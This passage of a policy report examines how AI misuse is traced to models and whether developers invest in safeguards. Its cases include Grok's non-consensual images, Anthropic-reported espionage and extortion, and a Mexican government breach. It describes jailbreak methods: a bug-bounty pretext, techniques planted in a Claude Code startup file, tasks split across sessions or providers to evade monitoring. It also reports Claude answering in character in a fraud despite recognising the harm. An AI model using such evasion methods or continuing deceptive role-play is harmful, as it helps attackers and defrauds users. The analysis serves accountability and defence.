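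The largest legal costs may still be to come. More than a dozen people have sued over images of themselves, according to UA.News' *Wirginia i Oregon pozywają SpaceX za sztuczną inteligencję Grok*. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue. Virginia wants the companies to give up their gains from the alleged practices and pay up to $2,500 per violation, and a court will have to decide the number of violations. New Mexico then sued Musk himself as well as his companies, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

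The EU's member states and Parliament responded to the case by banning AI systems that undress people without their consent, including obscure apps as well as Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Customers did not leave

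xAI seems to have done well commercially in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from Apptopia, which tracks app use, showing that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. This rise of 3.8 percentage points was unusually large compared with growth of about 1.1 points a month over the previous eleven months. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that downloads of the app surged just as the news broke. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, and did not mention the images.

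Any customers who left in disgust were too few to stop the growth, though this doesn't prove that the images attracted the new users. One reason may be that most of the people Grok harmed were not its users. A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself on X may have no xAI subscription to cancel, and the user who asked for the picture has little reason to leave because he got what he wanted.

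Evidence of any other commercial loss is thin. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and the warning about advertisers in its listing document describes a risk, not an actual loss. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX also disclosed a $530 million reserve for possible litigation losses, partly to cover complaints about Grok's images. The reserve dates from December, when the surge had barely begun, and also covers other matters, so it is a poor measure of what the images cost. Even the whole reserve is about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*.

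The clearest commercial loss came when governments cut off access. SpaceX told investors that inquiries into the images could cost it access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Malaysia restored access after X introduced new measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove particular tools.

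The timing of the restrictions also suggests that official pressure played a part. The first came three days after Ofcom contacted X. The second came four days after Indonesia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and on the same day that California began its own. The press mattered mainly because it alerted officials and measured the problem. xAI answered reporters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Its motives remain unknown, and the paywall of 8 January might have appealed to it even without pressure, since it could bring in subscribers. Virginia alleges that the companies profited in this way. xAI maintains that it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse.

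### Whether companies pay for safety only after visible damage

xAI's conduct fits this common claim fairly well. One expert said he had warned that Grok's image tool was waiting for someone to turn it into a weapon, as Vicens and Satter report. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Users were already undressing women with Grok in May of that year. The restrictions came only after millions of images and several government inquiries.

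But a single case of visible damage can't test the claim that companies pay for safeguards *only* after visible damage. Testing it would mean checking whether companies also build safeguards when nothing has gone wrong in public. The case also doesn't show how much xAI spent, because restricting a feature to subscribers or refusing a type of request need not cost much. Nor does it show whether xAI moved people to this problem from work on protections against weapons and hacking. Grok's results in safety tests are better evidence on that question.

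The case does count against one assumption in the worked example, that a failure costs the developer money once it becomes public. Anyone could identify the model for free and with certainty, and the publicity was worldwide, but Grok's market share rose. Even when everyone knows whose model did the harm, the developer loses money only if customers object or a government acts on behalf of those who do.

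## Espionage and extortion run through Claude: harm that only the developer could trace

Anyone on X could see that Grok had made the bikini pictures. When hackers use Claude, Anthropic's model, the public learns about it mostly from Anthropic. Much of that information comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved biological research or weapons software, but hacking operations were the largest group.

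Most of the hackers were spies or extortionists. Extortionists have to tell victims about the theft to get paid, while spies hope the victims never find out. Someone has to notice a harm before it can lead to a better safeguard, which usually happens with extortion but often doesn't with espionage. Neither kind of attacker has any reason to tell the victim which model they used.

### A spying campaign that reached hotel guests

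Anthropic labels its most extensive espionage case GTG-20006. At least one operator spoke Russian, and Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe and included ministries, embassies, military intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies.

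Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, but its count covers the operators' plans and scouting as well as their break-ins. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing a campaign that "hit" that many. The thefts that Anthropic describes were serious all the same:

- The operators took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
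- They copied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.
- From a government technology authority in North Africa they took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

According to Anthropic, the attackers used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though people chose whom to attack.

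Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or ended. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) supplies some dates, if the two companies are describing the same operators, as Anthropic indicates. Microsoft saw the group running AI-assisted operations from February 2026. From early May the group also tampered with Wi-Fi networks in hotels and similar venues to reach their guests. The attacks were still going on when Microsoft published its findings on 31 July, a date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*, so the campaign had lasted at least five months by then.

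Microsoft described the hotel attacks six weeks before Anthropic did. It wrote that the group used AI to support "a significant portion of these operations", and it suspected from the tidy explanatory comments in one of the group's programs that the author had used AI to write it. The second link, that someone establishes AI's part in the harm, therefore held. But Microsoft did not name the model, which it may or may not have known. It thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so readers could not work out the model from the thanks. They also could not tell how much Microsoft would have found out about the AI without the two developers.

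An earlier account better shows defenders seeing an attack but not the model. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) described the hotel attacks for the security firm ReliaQuest on 23 July, in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*. They found compromised networks in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and four web domains that they were confident belonged to a single operator. Microsoft lists the same four domains. Capraro and colleagues do not mention the attackers using AI. They thought the attackers' methods resembled those of a group tied to Russian military intelligence, a different service from the SVR, but did not attribute the campaign to that group.

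They had little reason to check whether the attackers had used an AI model. Their main advice was that companies should send all traffic from employees' laptops through the company's own network, which works either way.

### Attacks on somebody else's account

Several of the other operators used stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and those attacks appear to come from the owner.

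| Operators | Use of stolen keys | What they did with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it | One victim's key for about three weeks | Broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company, continued an attack on a non-profit and developed a shop for stolen payment cards |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker | Nothing but stolen keys for a month | Tracked 42 targets, including European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 |
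| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation | Switched to victims' keys on obtaining them | Attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed to reach it |

All these keys came from Anthropic's customers. The thieves did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

A stolen key lets a thief skip identity checks, which the owner has already passed. It also makes monitoring harder because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's ordinary ones, as the hacktivist intended.

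The theft also distorts the commercial signal. The developer earns money from the attacker's use unless it refunds the owner. An owner who notices the unexpected charges may well complain about the bill, and the obvious remedy is a new key. Such complaints give the developer a reason to improve its billing alerts, but much less reason to work out why Claude helped someone break into a retail chain.

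The victims of the extortion knew they had lost data. In another suspected ShinyHunters break-in, at a technology provider, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic says it contacted victims, but its published account doesn't name them. A passenger who hears that an airline has lost her details can't tell whether it was the airline in Anthropic's report.

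The hacktivist could also easily harm people who would have trouble learning that Claude was involved. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined stolen data of this kind with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and published a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Those people could find themselves on the site, but they could not learn from it that its author had built it with Claude.

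Sometimes even users don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic describes a fraudulent reseller that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to another company's model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. It also accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of sending almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If one of those customers had used the answers to commit a crime, police who seized the customer's computer would have found evidence pointing to Kimi instead of Claude.

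### Conversations that look harmless one at a time

A developer can miss harm even when it has every prompt. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

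The studio divided the work among several AI providers. Claude held the conversations. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make video calls and reassure suspicious users, and a third model produced profile pictures. None of the providers could see the whole business from its own records.

Each exchange also looked like ordinary role-play. An app whose users know they are flirting with software would send a model much the same text. The studio instructed Claude never to admit to being automated, but honest role-play apps also want a model to stay in character. The fraud lay in what the users believed and what they paid, and neither was visible in the conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character, including in some where users had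 disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

A screenshot would not have helped the users. It would have shown a friendly message from someone who appeared to be human, so it could not have embarrassed Anthropic the way an insulting chatbot embarrasses its owner.

Operators can also deliberately split up their work. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. But Anthropic concedes that its safeguards did worse when the same person spread the work over small tasks in separate sessions, a pattern that takes monitoring across sessions to detect.

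### How Anthropic rated 832 banned accounts

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and Anthropic's investigators had found others. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

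Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much damage the activity did or could do. Accounts rated medium risk or higher made up 33% of the total in the first six months and 56% in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The company was also rating misuse of its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data is anonymous.

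Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score. If they multiplied them, an account that had produced working malware would score zero whenever nobody could identify a victim, and they wanted to catch such accounts early. The formula for a developer's commercial loss does multiply its factors, so Anthropic's investigators could give a case a positive score even when it caused the company no commercial loss.

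Anthropic also used the results. Guru and colleagues report that it updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users. On its most capable models, it also added automatic blocks on activities such as developing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. It made these changes without waiting for a public scandal over a particular account. The fifth link, a changed safeguard, therefore occurred without the fourth, publicity, which is evidence against the idea that developers respond only to visible failures. But Anthropic doesn't report what the changes cost or how much they reduced misuse, so the changes don't show that its spending is in proportion to the harm.

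The study also cannot show how much misuse Anthropic misses, because it covers only the 832 accounts that Anthropic caught. Estimating the attribution gap, the share of harmful uses that nobody traces to a model, would require knowing how many attackers used Claude without getting caught. Outsiders occasionally help uncover some of these cases. Anthropic found one influence operation, which ran pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, after a tip from investigators who follow the Wagner mercenary group.

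### The first espionage disclosure and its critics

The highest-rated account holder in the study, with a score of 100, was GTG-1002. Anthropic had published threat reports in March and August 2025, but this was the first case in which it described AI carrying out much of a state's spying campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September. It published the report about two months later, on 13 November. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SC Media reported that only a handful of the roughly 30 targets were compromised.

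Two months is fairly quick compared with the 2026 cases. The public heard about the dating apps after about five months, and an operation that Anthropic shut down in December 2025 would have gone unreported for more than eight months. A developer may need that time to investigate and warn victims.

Many security specialists disliked the GTG-1002 report. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other people search their own networks for the same intruder. Beaumont also said the techniques were all off the shelf. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese and that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution.

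Outsiders can check some of the claims in Anthropic's 2026 report. It includes indicators of compromise for several of the hacking cases, names the malware GTG-20006 used, and lists the dating studio's domains and apps. A security team can use these details to confirm that the attackers exist and to check whether they got into its own network. Findings from Microsoft and ReliaQuest also support the report's account of the hotel attacks.

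These traces do not prove that Claude was involved. Only Anthropic can establish that, because the evidence is in prompts it holds, so readers still have to trust the company. Microsoft's statement about AI is the closest thing to outside confirmation, but it doesn't name Claude, and Anthropic helped with the investigation. An independent examiner with access to the conversations could verify Claude's involvement without releasing them publicly.

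Anthropic now largely agrees with Beaumont's other point. It says that none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI instead let attackers work faster and with less labour. One breach of a software company took a few hours from first access to bulk theft, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic thinks this would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier. That estimate is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison.

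### What the developer leaves out

Anthropic alone decided which cases to publish. It says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. These cases cannot show what most misuse looks like or how much of it there is. They also exclude any attacker Anthropic never detected, and the public has no list of the cases it detected but did not publish.

The selection may flatter Anthropic in less obvious ways. Every case ends with Anthropic stopping the activity on its own service. The company also stresses that it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Stronger safeguards could explain that, but attackers also had fewer opportunities to misuse either model. Fable 5 came out only in June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public.

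Other parts of the report are harder to explain as self-promotion. Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. It also admits that it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but that the system still runs on other models. A company interested only in its image could have omitted both facts, and outsiders would have struggled to find out.

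### What telling the public cost Anthropic

If the market punishes developers that reveal misuse, Anthropic should have suffered for its openness, while rivals that published less looked safer. Alternatively, these reports may work as advertising, because they make the company look vigilant and its models look powerful. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the GTG-1002 report "90% Flex 10% Value".

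There is little direct evidence of the cost. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded when either report came out, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted. Too many other things affect its revenue to isolate the effect of one publication. Khomyn reported that its expected valuation had reached as much as $2 trillion by the time of its stock market listing. That rules out a general collapse of confidence, but a modest loss could easily go unnoticed.

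Neither The Next Web nor CyberScoop reported a lost customer or cancelled contract in covering the 2026 report, though CyberScoop's article came out the week the report was published, too early to reflect gradual losses. Business customers did push back that summer against the 30-day retention rule, so the commercial pressure worked against a safeguard. There is no comparable sign of customers demanding better protection against hackers.

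The press was not especially hostile to Claude either. CyberScoop's headline was about what AI in general lets small groups of hackers do. The Next Web called the report Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse and gave much of its space to foreign governments and Chinese competitors. In November 2025, the sharpest critics had accused Anthropic of boasting and of giving defenders too little usable information. Few companies would want such publicity, but it is very different from a customer deciding that Claude is unsafe to buy.

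Anthropic's own behaviour suggests that it did not lose much business over the GTG-1002 report. Ten months later it published a much longer report, shortly before asking the public to buy its shares. A company that had lost a lot of business would probably have been more cautious. The evidence is circumstantial, but it points to disclosure advertising the company more than driving customers away. Anthropic may also have published the second report out of conviction, since it says that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, or out of prudence, because investors might take it worse if they learned of the cases after the listing.

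When revealing misuse costs a developer little, it has less reason to hide the misuse, but also less commercial reason to prevent it. The worked example assumed that each intrusion publicly linked to the model costs the developer $10 million. Suppose a case that the developer itself reveals costs it only $1 million. Even if people traced every intrusion they noticed, and half of those cases became public as before, the developer would lose only $5 million a year. A fix that halved the intrusions would save it $2.5 million and still cost $5 million. At $1 million per case, better model attribution could never make the fix worthwhile on commercial grounds alone.

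Other developers may not be treated as gently. If a company without Anthropic's reputation for care reported catching a spy, its customers might learn only that spies use its models. Staying silent is also safer for a developer when somebody else reports the case. Anthropic privately told the other AI companies that the dating studio had used their models but didn't name them in its report, so the public can connect only Claude with those 25,000 people.

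## Tracing an attack to a model from outside: the Mexican government breach and the limits of forensics

Anthropic decided which of its own cases to publish, but it had no such choice about a breach of Mexican government agencies that became public in February 2026, because outsiders had found the attacker's conversations with Claude. *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was testing new ways to watch hackers at work online when it found the conversations in material the attacker had left publicly accessible.

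The attacker's logs begin on 27 December 2025, according to Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026). By mid-February the attacker had broken into nine agencies and taken about 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit's list of the stolen data, given in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, includes 195 million tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and details of 3.6 million property owners. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the tax records probably include companies, dead people or duplicates.

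The conversations show how the attacker, whose identity is unknown, got Claude to help. The attacker claimed to be hunting for a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay people who find flaws in their systems. Claude objected when it was also told to delete logs, because an honest tester has no reason to hide. The attacker then stopped arguing and pasted a long list of break-in techniques into a file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads at the start of every session, so the jailbreak didn't have to be repeated. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

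The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the data he had stolen. It produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and he gave the reports to Claude to plan the next steps.

### What the developers and the agencies said

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. That wording suggests Anthropic learned of the attack from Gambit. If so, its monitoring had failed to stop someone who sent Claude more than a thousand prompts. Anthropic also said it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 has internal checks that can disrupt misuse. Opus 4.6 was already available when the story came out, so the publicity cannot have prompted those checks.

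OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules and that it had banned his accounts. The claimed refusals are hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. Its models may have refused openly malicious requests and accepted the analysis because summarising server data looks like ordinary office work. But Gambit also says that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through a network and on his chances of being detected.

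Several of the agencies denied being breached. The tax authority said its access logs showed no sign of a breach, and the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco said the attacker had affected only federal networks. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but the intrusion described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach* began in January 2026.

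Gambit had a commercial reason to emphasise the seriousness of the case, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. Two other security firms support its account. Oasis Security analysed files from the attacker's server and also found the Claude conversations and about 150 gigabytes of stolen data. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, was assisting Gambit, so its findings are less independent. It examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. It found that Claude had identified a server as a possible route to the utility's operational equipment and tried many passwords on it without success.

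In this case outsiders identified the model before some of the victims accepted that their data had been stolen. Even with the model known, there is little market feedback, because an agency that denies a breach can't complain to the developer about it and most of the people harmed, as with Grok, are unlikely to be paying customers.

### Records that attackers leave exposed

Conversation logs are the best evidence an outsider can get. They show which model the attacker used, what he asked for and what the model refused. An attacker could forge them, but the developer can check them against its own records, if it kept any. In the Mexican case, both developers found and banned accounts.

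Other attackers have been just as careless. In April 2026 researchers described Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into websites in bulk, after finding its operator's server exposed. It had been running since September 2025, and the researchers confirmed more than 900 break-ins. The operator used Claude mainly to maintain the software and pick out the most valuable victims, and Check Point Research reports no jailbreak. The operator may not have needed one, because requests to fix a program or sort a list don't necessarily look suspicious.

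Security firms now often name the models used in attacks. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) linked Claude to thefts from four Ukrainian organisations, and El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reported on attacks against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. In the second case, the security firm Straiker named Claude, Grok and Kimi, which come from three different developers.

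Outside investigations partly ease the worry that developers would rather not look for misuse. A young security firm has a commercial reason to investigate, because catching a hacker who used a famous model gets it attention. But these investigations mostly catch attackers who leave a server open, which a careful intelligence service is much less likely to do. Outsiders are therefore least likely to identify the model used in attacks by skilled people.

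A captured attacker might also tell investigators which model he used. Police would need his devices or the developer's records to confirm it, since he may misremember or want to shift the blame. Investigators have established which model was used in the Mexican breach, but they cannot get such testimony while the attacker remains unknown.

### Matching a developer's clues to a victim's logs

A developer can also help outsiders by publishing indicators of compromise, as Anthropic did for several of the hacking cases in its 2026 report.

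Clues from security firms can serve the same purpose. In the hotel attacks, a company could have found one of ReliaQuest's four web domains in its logs in July. Seven weeks later, Anthropic described what appears to be the same group, and the company could have learned from that description that Claude had probably played a part in the wider campaign.

The match connects the company to an operator, but it doesn't show that the operator used Claude against that company. Matching also works only if the developer has caught the attacker and published the indicators, and if the victim has kept its logs. Attackers can change servers at any time, so old indicators gradually stop matching new activity.

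### Malicious software that calls a model

Some malicious programs use an AI model while they run. If a developer or cloud company hosts the model, the program needs the service's address and usually an API key. An analyst who obtains a copy of the program can often see which service it contacts, and the company that runs the service can look up the key's owner.

PromptSpy, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and gets back instructions for staying in the list of recently used apps. It can also record the owner's PIN or unlock pattern and block attempts to uninstall it. Google's analysis clearly identifies Gemini as the model it calls, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026).

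The key is much less useful for identifying the person. PromptSpy's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling the program, so cancelling one key only interrupts them. A key may also have been stolen from a customer, or belong to an account created only for the attack. Verdict's *Google's threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* reports Google's finding that attackers automate account creation and move from one free trial to the next. The difficulty of identifying the person matters less for market feedback, which depends on knowing which model was used.

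None of this helps if the attacker had a model write the program beforehand. The finished program contains no key and never contacts the model, so investigators have only the code to examine.

### Judging a model by its code

Google faced this problem in May 2026, when it announced that criminals had prepared an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a widely used system administration tool. Google worked with the maker to fix it and thinks it may have prevented a mass attack.

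Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, based on the style of the script. The script was full of teaching notes, its layout was unusually tidy, and it gave the flaw a severity score that nobody had assigned. Google does not believe the attackers used Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, but it could not identify which model they used.

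Google could rule out its own model more easily than it could identify a rival's, because it can search Gemini's records but not other developers'. Outsiders have to trust that search, and Google has a stake in the result. Whichever developer supplied the model faced no consequences of its own, although the news may have hurt the reputation of AI companies in general.

An attacker can easily remove the traits Google noticed by deleting the notes or asking the model not to write any. Researchers have therefore tested whether software can recognise a model from deeper patterns in its code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested this on C programs. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models the same 250 programming tasks ten times each, producing 50,000 programs. They trained classifiers on some of these programs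 and tested them on the rest.

| Code tested | Candidate models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| C, two related OpenAI models | 2 | Up to 97.56% |
| JavaScript, models from five developers | 5 | 97.9% |
| JavaScript, closely related OpenAI models | 5 | 95.8% |
| JavaScript | 10 | 94.6% |
| JavaScript | 20 | 88.5% |
| JavaScript, scrambled and then partly restored | 20 | 79.94% |

Random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time, so even the last figure is well above chance. Accuracy fell less after milder changes. It was 91% after software stripped out comments and spacing, and 93% after it shortened variable names. The classifiers seem to rely on how a program is organised and how data moves through it, which an attacker can't change as quickly as the comments.

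Real investigations are harder than these tests. Every program in the JavaScript study came entirely from one of the 20 candidates, and the classifier always had to pick one. An attacker may use a model outside the candidate set, or combine code from two models with code copied from the internet. Tihanyi and colleagues also warn that a model's style can change quickly with new versions. They cite an earlier method for identifying human programmers that was 98% accurate on curated collections but much worse on realistic ones.

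A high accuracy rate can also mislead when a model is rare. Suppose one of the 20 models wrote 1% of all attack scripts, and the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the other models. Out of 1,000 scripts, the classifier would correctly assign about nine to this model and wrongly assign about six more, so roughly 40% of its attributions to the model would be wrong. If the model had written half of the scripts, fewer than 1% would be wrong.

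A large collection of code would help, because mistakes on single scripts tend to cancel out, and the Mexican attacker left more than 400 scripts. But even a confident match is not proof, and it may be most useful for helping investigators decide which developer to ask. That developer can then search its stored conversations for the code, though under the usual rules for API customers it has 30 days to do so, if it kept anything at all.

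### What a proof of impossibility covers

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that identifying a model from its output is sometimes impossible even in principle. They treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees texts from an unknown model one at a time and guesses which model it is after each. The investigator succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right model. An adversary chooses the order of the texts, but every text the model can produce eventually appears.

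If the number of possible models is unlimited, the investigator may never identify the right one. Suppose a general model can write anything, and that for any finite set of texts, someone could have trained a copy to produce only those texts. However many texts the investigator has seen, the original or one of the copies could have written them all, so the investigator can never tell which did.

The investigator can identify the source if there are a limited number of models and each can produce a different set of texts. But almost any real model can be made to write almost anything, so real models differ mainly in how often they write a given text. Cebrian and colleagues therefore construct two imaginary models that write only rows of the letter x, of any length. Half of the first model's rows have an even number of letters, compared with a sixth of the second's. If an adversary presents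 one x, then two, then three, and so on, the investigator sees the same sequence from both models and can't tell them apart.

The same example shows how much depends on the adversary. If the rows arrived as the models naturally produced them, the investigator could count the even ones, and 20 or 30 rows would usually be enough. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that frequencies could then identify a model. They defend their harsher assumption as standard practice in cryptography, and argue that unlimited data already favours the investigator. The amount of data does favour the investigator, but its order does not.

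An intruder in a hurry is unlikely to rearrange thousands of lines of code to hide the patterns a model leaves, and the JavaScript results suggest that those patterns survive substantial rewriting. Investigators also rarely need a conclusive answer, because a likely suspect is enough to approach a developer. The proof covers only attribution from output, so it doesn't rule out attribution from conversation logs or keys. Cebrian and colleagues therefore go too far in calling attribution "provably impossible" in realistic settings, though they are right that no method based on output can be guaranteed to work against an attacker who tries to defeat it.

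Their second argument is about the number of possible models. The catalogue they used listed 359 language models and 112 datasets by January 2025. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on new data. Each open model then has 113 possible versions, the original and one for each dataset. The total across all models passed 30,000 by 2025 and was doubling about every six months. If people combine up to three datasets, it approaches ten million.

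Most of those possible versions probably do not exist, and many would be small variations on one developer's model. Investigators don't need to distinguish every variation to find out whose model an attacker started from.

### What changes when the model is open-weight

All of these methods work less well against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because no company has a copy of what he typed.

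| Evidence | Model that its developer runs | Open-weight model on the attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on an exposed server | Name the model, and the developer may be able to confirm it | Name the model, and no company can confirm it |
| Malicious software | The key leads to an account | No outside key needed, though the program may still name the model |
| Published indicators | The developer can publish them if it catches the attacker | The developer has nothing to publish |
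| Style of the code | A limited list of candidates | Possibly an unpublished version that nobody can test |
| Testimony | The developer may be able to check it | Police need the computer itself |

Identifying the model would also do less good, because the developer can't close the attacker's account or add a safeguard to files he has already downloaded. It can only improve the next version, and he can keep using the old one.

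Many attackers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which leaves records with the host but none with the developer. EvilTokens, a fraud service that criminals can subscribe to, used Meta's Llama models through a host called Groq. After a customer gained access to a victim's Microsoft account, one Llama model read up to 5,000 emails to find bank details and payment deadlines, and a larger one drafted fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. EvilTokens used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails for its customers.

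Check Point Research thinks the sellers did this deliberately, to keep the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. OpenAI saw the least incriminating part of the fraud, since a translated business email gives little reason for suspicion. After researchers exposed EvilTokens, the service stayed online and its sellers announced more AI features.

Stricter monitoring could push more attackers to run open models on their own computers, which some users of criminal forums already recommend as a way to avoid being watched. Developers that monitor their services would then see less misuse and might conclude that their safeguards were working, while the attacks continued with models that nobody could trace. Other forum users prefer commercial models because they work better and, in their view, the restrictions are easy to remove. The attacker in the Mexican breach evidently agreed,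 since he kept using Claude after it refused him. Developers' records will remain useful as long as their models are enough better than the free ones for attackers to risk being traced.

### How often anyone finds out

Check Point Research reports that attackers' mistakes or AI providers' monitoring, not victims' defences, exposed every operation in its digest. It explains that commands run by an AI resemble a skilled human's work closely enough to get past current defences, and concludes that attacks with stolen keys or privately run models "remain unclassified" unless the attacker makes a mistake.

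This strongly supports the claim that victims rarely discover a model's part in an attack, but it doesn't give a rate. The digest covers only a handful of operations, all already known to involve AI. If a company caught an intruder and never asked whether he had used a model, the case would not appear. To estimate a rate, investigators would have to record, for every break-in, whether they looked for signs of AI and what they found. Even then, where a model's commands look like a person's, finding no sign of AI would be little evidence that none was used.

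Cases that outsiders discover can still test a developer's monitoring, because the developer did not choose them. If Anthropic disclosed whether it had already banned each attacker exposed this way, anyone could estimate the share of attackers it catches. The estimate would probably be too high, since people careless enough to leave their servers open may be easier for Anthropic to catch too. Judging by Anthropic's own statement, the Mexican attacker would count as a miss.

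## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account: what changed once the public knew

OpenAI's monitoring caught the person who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and considered telling the police but decided not to. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the school, and then herself. The public learned of the ban from The Wall Street Journal ten days after the attack.

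The effect of publicity is hard to isolate in this case. Canadians heard about OpenAI's looser rule for alerting the police only after the story broke, although the company already had the banned account's records. But OpenAI also learned in February that someone it had banned had killed eight people, and it says it had begun revising the rule before then.

### From the ban to the first report

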